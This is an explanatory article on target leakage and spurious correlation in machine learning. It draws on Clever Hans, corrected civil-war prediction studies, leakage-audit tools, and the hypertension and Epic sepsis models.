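# Target leakage and spurious correlation: finding machine learning systems that are right for the wrong reasons

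## What it means to be right for the wrong reason, and why a test score does not show it

A machine learning system can give correct answers throughout testing and still be right for the wrong reason. The problem is called target leakage when the system relies on information it will not have once deployed, and spurious correlation when it relies on a cue that just happened to accompany the answer in the data its developers collected.

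The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and was nearly always correct, but he was watching for small movements of his questioner's head. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* how he discovered this, mainly by asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer.

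Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he could not. He was responding to movements that questioners made without meaning to: a slight stoop started the tapping, and a slight upward jerk of the head ended it. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

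### Features, targets and the held-out test

In supervised learning, a developer gathers past cases whose outcomes are known. Each case has features, which are the inputs the model receives (such as a patient's age or the pixels of an X-ray), and a target, or label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded targets as closely as possible, so nobody writes the decision rule by hand. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of training cases perfectly, and that the developer has only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds.

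A model could fit its training cases by memorising them, so developers keep some cases back for a held-out test. They usually split the collection at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. Because the split is random, both parts contain the same mix of cases from the same source, apart from chance differences. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

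The score may be plain accuracy, but it is often AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If a model gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four pairs of ill and healthy patients correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

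### Leakage, contamination and spurious cues

The held-out score is a forecast of how well the model will do at the prediction moment, when it must answer in real use. Only information that exists by then is legitimate. Target leakage occurs when the features include information about the target that would not be available at that moment. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) framed this idea in terms of what a model may legitimately use.

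*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study predicting high blood pressure that included, as a feature, whether the patient took drugs for it. Doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so in the collected records the feature nearly duplicates the answer. A new patient who hasn't been diagnosed takes no such drug, whatever their blood pressure, so the feature is useless for predicting whether it is high.

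Train-test contamination occurs when the test data influence in any way how a model is built or chosen. It is a fault in the testing, and it can occur even when every feature is legitimate. For example, if the same record is in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on a record whose answer was in its training data.

For someone checking a model, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the target that holds in the collected data but not in the setting where the model will be used. In the textbook case, a model learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels in deserts. The model can succeed on these photographs by relying on the background colour, but a model that does this will mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

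When a model is in use, a leaked feature is missing or has a different value from the one in the records. A spurious cue is still present, since every photograph has a background, but it no longer correlates with the target. An auditor can therefore look for leaked features by comparing the date each value was recorded with the time of the prediction. A spurious cue such as green grass passes this check because it was in the picture before anyone asked about the animal. Finding such a cue takes knowledge of how the pictures came about, or pictures from somewhere else.

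A data set may contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, therefore use the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing mostly on water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on every picture of a waterbird. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

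### Where the definitions diverge

Not all researchers define leakage the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between features and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Their taxonomy of eight types therefore includes sampling bias in the test set, such as testing a model on data from one region and making claims about another. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count this as leakage, but argue that it has the same cause, a spurious correlation between features and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. That is a fair argument for judging whether a published score is too high. Their broad definition is less useful for repairing a system, because deleting a leaked column and collecting data from a second region are very different tasks.

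Researchers have applied all these labels to one much-cited case. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a position that differed between hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan list the study under leakage, Bell and Wang use it to introduce spurious correlation, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues present it as a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

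"Spurious" is probably the loosest of these words. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, where two things vary together by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do reasonably well, and would probably continue to.

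Machine learning researchers mostly call a correlation "spurious" for reasons other than causation. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that appealed to causation. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation does not carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it (some papers made several of these complaints). Whether a correlation counts as spurious therefore depends on the purpose. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird pictures. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own appearance would be spurious.

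### Shortcuts pass the usual test

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on i.i.d. test data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from them. Most conceivable rules do badly even on the training cases. Others do well only on the training cases, so they fail the i.i.d. test. Shortcuts and the rule the designers intended both pass it, and only testing under changed conditions can distinguish them.

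In their toy experiment, a small neural network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. It fell to guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned where the objects were, not what they looked like. At least two other rules would have passed the held-out test: going by shape, as a person would, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test can separate these three rules, though randomising the size of the objects would rule out pixel counting. The training pictures also contained nothing from which the network could have inferred that shape was the intended basis.

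### Why the held-out test can favour the wrong rule

With the stars and moons the competing rules roughly tie. A held-out test can do worse than that and put the wrong rule first.

A developer has two rules for the same yes-or-no task. The intended rule is right 90% of the time, both in the collection and in use. The cue rule answers as the cue indicates, so it is right whenever the cue and target agree, which happens in 95% of cases in the collection and 60% of cases in use. On test cases held out at random from the collection, the intended rule therefore averages 90% accuracy and the cue rule 95%. A developer who chooses by test score will choose the cue rule and expect 95% accuracy, but get 60% in use.

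Training also relies on average error. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average error over the training cases. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that this method takes no account of which attributes are spurious. In the collection, the cue rule's average error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, half the intended rule's 0.10. In use, the cue rule's average error is 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, four times the intended rule's.

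Suppose that the cue gives the right answer 95% of the time and the intended feature 90% of the time. Suppose also that yes and no are equally common, and that the two rules make their errors independently and equally often on either answer. When they disagree, the odds that the cue is correct are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or 19 to 9. A model with access to both signals is therefore most accurate on the collection if it always follows the cue and ignores the intended feature.

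A larger test makes the problem worse because the cue rule becomes more likely to score higher. Again assuming that errors are independent, we expect it to do so in about 96 of every 100 held-out sets of 200 cases, and in practically every set of 2,000. Adding cases from the setting of use helps only if there are enough of them. If they make up a share *w* of the test, the cue rule scores 0.95 − 0.35*w*, which drops below 0.90 only when *w* exceeds one seventh.

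The collection contains some evidence against the cue rule. The cue and target disagree in 50 of the 1,000 held-out cases, and the cue rule gets none of those right, while the intended rule gets about 45. But these cases make up only 5% of the average, and someone must already suspect the cue to pick them out. Ye and colleagues build such exceptions into their formal definition, which covers attributes that appear in more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. That is worse for an auditor, because the collection then contains no exceptions and the cue rule scores 100%.

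A test set cannot reveal a fault it shares with the training data, and splitting the data at random ensures that both sets share it. The column of blood-pressure drugs is also filled in for the held-out patients, and the held-out cows also stand on grass. Contamination is easier to detect because the fault lies in how the old test set was handled. A fresh batch of cases from the same source, unused during development, will expose the inflated score. But that batch would still contain the leaked column or the grassy backgrounds, which would be as misleading as before.

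Hans had passed tests of this kind. He could answer new questions because whoever asked them knew the answer and stood where he could see them. A commission that examined him in September 1904 correctly found no trickery. Incomplete changes to the test conditions could also mislead. In one series of 108 trials with blinders that were too small, Pfungst could be sure in only 25 that Hans had not seen the questioner, and Hans got 24% of those right. In another 39 trials it was doubtful whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the score for "unseen" trials to about half correct and makes it look as though Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

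What to change in a test depends on where the model will be used. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who want correlations to generalise rarely specify to which data, and no rule can hold under every distribution. The 60% in the example applies to one setting. In another, the cue might agree with the target 93% of the time, and the cue rule would be the better choice. Nobody can work out that number from the collection or the test score, so it has to come from someone who knows how the data arose and what will be different when the model is in use.

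## Why the whole pipeline has to be visible, from data collection to use

Few projects include anyone who knows both how the data arose and what will be different once the model is in use. Usually one team extracts the data, another trains the model and a third acts on its predictions. Even if each team does its job correctly, the resulting system can still have target leakage.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients will need intensive care. A database engineer exports one row per patient with the current value of every field, including the consultant in charge, as she does for the billing department. A data scientist sees nothing odd about a column called "consultant", splits the rows at random and gets an excellent test score. But whenever a patient moved to intensive care, an intensive care consultant took over, and the new name replaced the old one in the database.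 On admission, the nurse using the model enters the consultant on duty, as the form requires, and the predictions are poor. Only someone who had seen the database, the training table and the admission form together could have spotted the problem.

Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that hurried work creates later. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems also build up debt at the level of the whole system, where reviewers looking at a single piece of code won't find it. The learning code is a small part of a working system, which also has to collect data, compute features and deliver predictions. In one of their examples, a team feeds another team's model output into its own system without telling anyone, so the model's owners can't know what a change will break. Roth (2026),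 in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, puts leakage in the same category and concludes that asking practitioners to be careful will not fix it.

*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), by Sambasivan and colleagues, also at Google, studied "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data compounds and causes harm later. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for high-stakes uses, such as health care and wildlife conservation, in India, East and West African countries and the United States. Of those interviewed, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45% reported two or more in a single project. One cause was poor documentation of data that passed between organisations. These are self-reports from a small, non-random sample, and they don't measure how common leakage is, because a cascade can involve many other problems. The interviews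 do suggest that data problems often surface far from where they began.

### Four papers that predicted civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan traced this kind of failure in detail in research on civil war. Political scientists had long explained past wars with logistic regression, which gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. Several later papers reported much better predictions of war from more complex methods, such as the random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.

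Kapoor and Narayanan collected 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen focused on predicting civil war and scored their models on held-out data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of all 12 and found leakage in four, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. The appendix to an early version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), describes each error and gives the scores before and after correction.

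The first paper, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), went wrong when filling gaps in its data. Country statistics have many gaps, which researchers often impute, or estimate from the values they do have. Muchlinski and colleagues imputed the training and test sets together, using a program that drew on every other column, including the one recording whether a war broke out. Over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 features had no test values at all. The model was therefore tested almost entirely on estimated values, which were based partly on the outcomes it was meant to predict.

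The effect is visible in the random forest's most important feature, agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy. In the original data, cases of war and peace overlap heavily on this feature. The imputed training values fall into two separate clusters, one for war and one for peace, and the peaceful test cases lie close to the peaceful training cases. A random forest can learn that a narrow band of values means peace, whereas logistic regression can only make the risk of war rise or fall steadily with exports. The leak therefore raised the random forest's score and gave it an advantage over logistic regression.

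Kapoor and Narayanan checked this explanation with artificial data. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, with one feature that was on average one standard deviation higher for war. The best possible rule here is right about 69% of the time. They then deleted more and more of the feature's values and filled them in with Muchlinski and colleagues' imputation method. The measured accuracy kept rising as more values went missing, even though deleting values destroys information and, with 95% of them gone, the best possible rule should be right only about 51% of the time.

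The next two papers, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), had the same error. They did not use Muchlinski and colleagues' test set, but they split the imputed version of the training table into training and test parts of their own. About 17% of the table's values had originally been missing. The new splits did not remove the error, because the program had already filled in those values. The imputed version also has "peace" in 777 rows where the original data set did not record whether a war began. Muchlinski and colleagues did not share the code that produced the imputed version, so it is unclear why.

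Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake (not the Kaufman of *Leakage in data mining*). They predicted whether a civil war was under way in a given country and year, and 17 of their features leaked. Thirteen recorded information about the wars themselves, such as how many were in progress according to other researchers' lists. A war could change the other four, which included population and income per person, so only values from an earlier year were legitimate. One column held a war's estimated duration and was blank unless a war had begun. Kaufman and colleagues replaced the blanks with zeros, so any duration above zero meant there was a war.

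The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression. The first three rows are AUCs and the last is plain accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
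| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

After correction, the complex models in the first two papers perform worse than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead over logistic regression shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01, and when it is tested only on years later than the training data, it scores 0.77 to logistic regression's 0.80. In the fourth paper, a rule that predicts war wherever there was one the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and no corrected model beats it.

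The corrected scores are more trustworthy than the originals, but they don't establish how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a test set missing 95% of its values is a poor basis for any estimate, however carefully someone fills the gaps. They also point out that the right way to fill gaps early in the pipeline depends on how the model will be used at the end of it. If cases will arrive one at a time, filling the gaps in a whole test set together gives the model information it won't have in use.

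### What the papers could not show

According to the study's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, none of these errors could be detected from the published text. Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set, but a checker needed their code to see that the imputation had combined the training and test sets, and their data to see how little of the test set was real. For Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang, even the paper's own code was not enough, because the error was in a file that someone else had prepared. For Kaufman and colleagues, a checker had to look up the column names in the data set's documentation, because a name like "cowwars" does not make clear that the column counts civil wars in progress.

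Most reviews of leakage examine only the text of papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan treat their May 2024 count of 648 affected papers as a lower bound. These errors do not necessarily mean the researchers were careless. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

Access to the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault. Two critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' methods appeared in 2019, and the team responded with revised code that addressed both. But the critics had missed the largest problem, the joint imputation, which was in both the original code and the revision. One of the critiques was Wang's article, which reused the paper's imputed table and so inherited the problem.

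### What an auditor should assemble

The civil war papers suggest four records that an auditor needs before running any test. The first is the origin of each column: who or what enters the value, whether anything later overwrites it, and how blanks were filled. This record would have exposed the war-duration column and the consultant column in the hospital example.

The auditor also needs the exact version of the code for every step from the raw extract to the final score. Steps that ran before the official script are the most likely to be missing. If a project starts from somebody else's cleaned data, the auditor needs the original file too. Comparing the two files revealed the 777 unexplained cases of "peace".

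A record of the splits should list the rows in each set and show when in the pipeline the data was split. It should also include the number of times anyone scored a model on the test set, since choosing between models by their test scores contaminates the test set.

Finally, someone has to write down the decision that the model will inform: who will act on a prediction, when, and for which cases. Kaufman and colleagues' abstract described the task as predicting the onset of civil war, but their model predicted whether a war was going on. The second task is much easier because whether a country was at war last year is a strong predictor of whether it is at war this year, but the model would be of little use to a government that wants advance warning. Someone inspecting the columns could not detect this mismatch without a statement of what the prediction was for.

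### Forms that ask for the argument

Kapoor and Narayanan have turned part of this into a form called the model info sheet. Researchers answer its 21 questions to argue that the test data stayed separate from the training data at every step, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the scientific claim is about. Researchers with hundreds of features can justify them in groups, as long as the justification covers every feature. Most papers that base scientific claims on machine learning make none of these three arguments, except for a partial version of the first when they report a held-out score.

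In 2024 a group of 19 researchers from several disciplines, including both of them, published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions they had agreed on. It covers a whole study, from the stated goal and data quality to how far the results generalise, and leakage is one part of it.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheet on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have detected every error. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what the errors were. Muchlinski and colleagues could have written in good faith that their test set was separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a completed sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may falsely reassure a reviewer, and that authors and reviewers who lack expertise may miss subtle leaks. They argue that a specific written claim is still easier to challenge than no claim, which seems right.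 Someone answering the question "does any preparation step use both sets?" would at least have gone back to the imputation code.

Roth is more critical of checklists, arguing that ones such as REFORMS did not stop results affected by leakage from shaping the conclusions of whole fields. He cites a 2025 analysis of psychiatric brain imaging, but REFORMS was only a year old by then, and most of the studies analyzed were probably finished before it existed. The analysis is therefore not a fair test of his criticism, which may still turn out to be correct.

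### Automatic checks

A static analyser reads a program without running it. To find leakage, it labels each variable as holding training data, test data or a mixture, and raises an alarm when test data reach a training step. Roth describes two such tools. One, by Yang and colleagues (2022), detects three kinds of leakage, including preparation steps that use both sets, with 92.9% accuracy. The other, by Drobnjaković and colleagues (2024), was tested on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 93%, but this does not measure how many leaks it missed.

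*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents an R package that examines the data and the predictions as well as the procedure. The package keeps all of a patient's records together when it splits the data, and it estimates preparation steps such as imputation from the training data alone. It then audits the finished model. One test shuffles the recorded outcomes many times and checks whether the model's predictions fit the real outcomes better than the shuffled ones.

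Korkmaz tried this test on 9,000 simulated data sets, some with planted leaks. It worked well when no legitimate feature predicted the outcome. It detected a leaked average of each patient's outcomes in 85% of data sets with 100 cases and in all larger ones, and it gave a false alarm on 6% to 9% of data sets without leaks. But when legitimate features did predict the outcome, it also flagged 84% of the data sets without leaks, because it detects any successful prediction, whether or not a leak caused it. Developers usually hope that their features are predictive, so for them an alarm from this test alone is weak evidence of a leak.

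The package therefore also scans for features that predict the outcome suspiciously well. In a case study with 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, Korkmaz planted a copy of the outcome blurred with random noise, along with two weaker leaks, and the three together raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.81. The scan of single features missed all three, because it flags a feature only if that feature alone has an AUC of at least 0.95, and even the blurred copy reached only 0.77. A second scan, which looks at the features jointly, distinguished the leaking data from the clean data, but in simulations with real signal it flagged the clean data sets too. Korkmaz states that the package can't prove that data are free of leakage, and that no audit can reconstruct a grouping (such as which samples came from the same patient) if the user leaves it out.

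Roth's workflow grammar tries to prevent the error instead of detecting it afterwards. It is a set of eight commands for building and testing a model, and the software refuses to run them in an invalid order. The first command, *split*, divides the data into training, validation and test sets and registers a digital fingerprint of each. Developers can compare models on the validation set as often as they like using *evaluate*. When they have chosen one, they run *assess* on the test set. Four constraints apply:

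- A developer can assess each test set only once, so nobody can try several models on it and report the best.
- Preparation, such as imputation or rescaling, has to come after the split and use only the data meant for training.
- Each command accepts only the right kind of input, so a developer can't train on test data or evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet.
- Training accepts only data that *split* has registered, which blocks features that someone selected using the whole data set.

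Roth acknowledges five gaps in the software. One is that its register lasts for only one session, so if a developer restarts the program and splits the same data again, the software treats the test set as new. The most serious gap for an auditor is that a column in the raw data may already encode the target under another name when the table first reaches *split*. The software accepts such a column because it checks only the history of the rows and has no information about what a column means.

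The civil war papers show why the whole pipeline has to be visible. The grammar would have blocked Muchlinski and colleagues from imputing their training and test sets together, and a static analyser that could read their code would have had a good chance of catching that step. Both would have missed the problem in Colaresi and Mahmood's table, because someone else's program had already filled in the missing values. Both would also have missed all 17 of Kaufman and colleagues' leaking columns. The single-feature scan in bioLeak would probably have flagged the columns that counted wars in progress, since they nearly duplicate the target, but population and income could easily have fallen below its threshold. Finding those leaks takes someone who knows that war reduces both population and income.

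### Objections to seeing everything

Assembling all this takes a lot of work. Peer reviewers often receive no code or data, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that even those who do rarely have time to rerun an analysis. One way to save effort is to start with the most impressive results. In their study, all four papers claiming that complex models outperformed simpler ones contained a leak, and they found no errors in the other eight. The sample is only 12 papers from one field, but it supports the common instinct to check surprisingly good scores first.

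A small trial in real use is a good way to check whether a model works without inspecting the whole pipeline, if outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm. Kapoor and Narayanan describe such trials as one of the most common recommendations for engineering projects. The hospital would discover within weeks that its predictions were poor, although it would still have to trace the pipeline to find out why. A trial is less useful for predicting civil wars, which are rare and may take years to begin, or when a wrong prediction could seriously hurt someone.

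The case for tools that prevent leakage also lacks direct evidence. Nobody has yet shown that people who use Roth's grammar make fewer errors, and Roth, who develops and distributes the software, calls this the central open question. He proposes an experiment in which some students write their analyses with the grammar and others with a standard library, and an automatic checker counts the leaks with no information about which group wrote the code. If the effect is large, 25 students in each group should be enough to detect it. He accepts that the result could be negative, since developers can switch the guards off or prepare their data in another program first. He expects the question to become more pressing as language models write analysis code faster than people can review it.

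Proprietary models are the hardest case, since a buyer may receive neither the training data nor the code. Machine learning competitions offer a partial solution, because an impartial organiser keeps the test data secret until the end. This prevents most contamination, but a secret test set from the hospital's database would still have included the misleading column. A supplier could let an independent inspector examine the data and code it withholds from customers, but the buyer already controls the data the model receives in use. The hospital can list the inputs the model requires, note what each will contain when a patient is admitted, and ask the supplier whether the training records contained the same information.

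## Checking that every input would exist when the prediction is made

Once the auditor knows how the data arose and what the model is for, they can check the inputs one at a time. *Leakage in data mining* defines a feature as legitimate for a given target if the model's users can observe it for the purpose of inferring that target. If any feature fails this test, the model has a leak. When the target lies in the future, the auditor mostly needs to check whether each input would exist when the prediction is made.

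The same paper proposes a method called learn-predict separation. Whoever collects the data tags each value with the targets it can legitimately be used to predict. In forecasting, the tag is the date the value became known. The developer then builds each training row only from values legitimate for that row's target, as if predicting the target at the time. All the training data must also be legitimate for every test case, so a model tested on data from 2023 must not learn from data from 2024.

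### Fixing the moment and dating the values

The first step is to decide when the prediction will be made. BigDATAwire (2020) gives the example of a trip planner. A forecast made just before departure can use current traffic and weather, while one made the day before can't use them but leaves the traveller time to change plans. These are two different models, and training the day-before model on a table built for the other would cause leakage, because the table would include conditions recorded at departure.

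The moment of prediction has to be one that a user could recognise without knowing the outcome. "When the application arrives" qualifies, but "four hours before the patient develops sepsis" doesn't, because hospital staff can't know in advance when that will be. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Researchers have often set up its prediction in this second way. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, 19 of which trained models on records that ran up to a known onset.

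Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so researchers must choose some other moment for them. An early version of one study, by Futoma and colleagues, used the time of discharge. Patients about to go home are usually stable, so they are easy to tell apart from patients about to develop sepsis. When the team compared patients at matching points in their stays, performance dropped drastically. Sixteen of the 22 studies gave no details of how they matched patients.

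The next step is to record when each value became available to the model, which may be later than the event it describes. A laboratory may take a blood sample at nine and enter the result at noon, so a prediction at ten can't use it. Ghani, Walsh and Wang, in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, say that in their experience problems with time are the most common source of leaks. Two software vendors describe typical examples in their documentation. Kumo's *How do I handle time correctness to prevent data leakage* warns about a column that counts items sold by the end of the week but is timestamped at the beginning. DataRobot notes that if a record has a date but no time, nobody can tell whether an event on the day of a loan request came before or after the request. The safe choice is to exclude that day's events.

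The developer then rebuilds each past row as it stood at its prediction moment. This requires a history of changes, because a table of current values may no longer contain the earlier ones. *Target Leakage in Machine Learning* (Guts, 2018) recommends asking whether each column will exist at the prediction moment and what values it can have then. Asking the second question would have exposed the leak in the hospital's "consultant" column.

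### A loan table before and after the rebuild

Suppose a bank wants to predict, on the day someone applies for a loan, whether that person will default within a year. In March 2026 an analyst exports the records of six loans from 2024. One column counts collection calls, which staff make to customers who have fallen behind on payments.

| Loan | Applied | Calls in the export | Calls by application date | Monthly income in the export | Monthly income on application date | Defaulted |
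|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 March | 6 | 0 | £2,100 | £2,100 | Yes |
| B | 11 March | 0 | 0 | £3,400 | £3,400 | No |
| C | 2 April | 9 | 1 | £1,900 | £1,900 | Yes |
| D | 15 April | 2 | 2 | £2,000 | £2,000 | No |
| E | 7 May | 4 | 0 | £0 | £2,500 | Yes |
| F | 20 May | 0 | 0 | £2,900 | £2,900 | No |

In the export, every borrower who defaulted has more calls than every borrower who didn't, so the number of calls alone has an AUC of 1.0. To rebuild the column, the analyst needs the dated call log. According to the log, staff made all the calls to A and E, and eight of the nine to C, after the borrower had defaulted on this loan. The other call to C and both calls to D were about earlier loans and took place before the application. With only these three calls, the column ranks 4 of the 9 pairs of defaulters and non-defaulters correctly, counting ties as half, and its AUC falls to 0.44.

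The rebuild also corrects the income column, which nobody had suspected. E lost his job five months after applying, and the bank's system overwrote his income with zero. Ranking the loans by income, with lower income treated as a sign of default, gives an AUC of 0.89 in the export and 0.78 after the rebuild. Six loans are far too few to estimate either figure reliably, but the export would also overstate the AUC in a large table if many defaulters had lost their jobs after applying.

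Deleting the whole "calls" column would have removed the leak, but also some legitimate information about how C and D had handled earlier debts. Blanking only the cells that contained later calls would have been worse, because the blanks would mark the defaulters. If the bank had kept only the totals, the analyst would have had to drop the column. The bank could then start saving a copy of each application's inputs on the day it arrives, to get trustworthy rows for the next model.

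### Warning signs when the dates are missing

Auditors often have no change history and have to look for symptoms instead. The simplest method is to score each feature on its own and start with the ones that predict best. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* recommends looking hardest at any input that works too well. The consultancy describes a trading system that used prices from three days centred on the current one, so its inputs included the next day's price. *Controlling Leaks* describes a prostate cancer model with an extremely effective predictor called PROSSURG. The name suggests it recorded prostate surgery, which would normally follow the diagnosis.

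A high score is a reason to ask where a feature came from, but it doesn't prove a leak. Civil war last year, for example, is a legitimate feature that predicts civil war this year very well. A leak can also score low, as Korkmaz's blurred copy of the outcome did when it fell below the scan's threshold. It is therefore safer to check the features in order, from the highest score down, than to rely on a fixed threshold.

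Identifiers are worth checking separately, since a patient number should contain no medical information. In the KDD Cup 2008, a data mining competition, entrants had to find cancer in mammograms of around 1,700 patients. Siemens had converted the images into 117 numeric features whose meaning was unknown, according to a summary by one of the winners on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe how they won, and list predictive information in the patient identifier as one of their three most important components. The identifier was probably predictive because the organisers had pooled patients from several institutions, which used different ranges of numbers and had different rates of cancer.

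Checking when each input became available would not have caught this leak, because a patient has a number before anyone examines the mammogram. But a new hospital would assign its own numbers, with no such relationship to cancer. An auditor can test for this kind of leak by training a model on only the identifiers, row order and file names. If it does better than chance, someone should find out why. *Medical Data Mining*, by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, discusses how leakage affects proof-of-concept projects as well as competitions. Leakage can do more harm in a pilot than in a competition, since a company may build a product on the inflated results.

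An auditor can also remove the last day of data before each outcome, then the last week, then the last month, and score the model each time. Some decline is normal because most events become easier to predict as they approach. A leak is more likely if the score drops sharply at one point, especially if that is when someone discovered the outcome or started to act on it.

### Blood pressure drugs and the date of the target

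In the hypertension study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, the features had acceptable dates. The study is *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (2018), by Ye and colleagues (not the Ye of *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* reproduces the study's abstract and part of a later critique. The researchers used health records from across Maine, covering 823,627 patients for 2013 and 680,810 for 2014, to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year. The model's AUC was 0.917 on the first group and 0.870 on the second, and the state had already put it into use.

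The paper's appendix ranked the features by importance, and five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argued that the model might be identifying people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet include the diagnosis.

Those prescriptions were on record before the prediction, and a doctor in Maine could have looked them up. The error was in the date of the target, the diagnosis. The study counted a case as new in the year when the diagnosis first appeared in the records, but a patient already taking lisinopril had probably been diagnosed earlier, perhaps by a doctor whose records the researchers did not have. Testing on a second year of data could not reveal this error, because some diagnoses were recorded late in both years.

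The critique shows that leakage is possible but does not measure how much of the 0.870 depends on it. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for other conditions, such as heart failure, so a few of those patients may have developed high blood pressure later. The researchers could settle the question by scoring the model only on people who were not taking any of these drugs at the start. Those are also the only people who would learn something new from a warning.

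*Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (2022) proposes tests called backward baselines, which show how much a model's predictions reflect the past instead of the future. One of them needs only the predictions and some background variables, so an outsider could run it without access to the model. In Maine, an auditor could treat the drugs as background and measure how well they alone reproduce the risk scores. A close match would mean that the model was mostly picking out people already under treatment.

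### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Antibiotics caused a similar problem in Epic Systems' sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction models in medicine. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high enough score triggers an alert. The alert is meant to get treatment started sooner, since delays increase the risk of death.

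*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely reasons for the poor results of version 1 of the model. An order for antibiotics is in the record by the time the model calculates its next score, so it passes a simple date check. But a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order comes after the decision it was meant to prompt.

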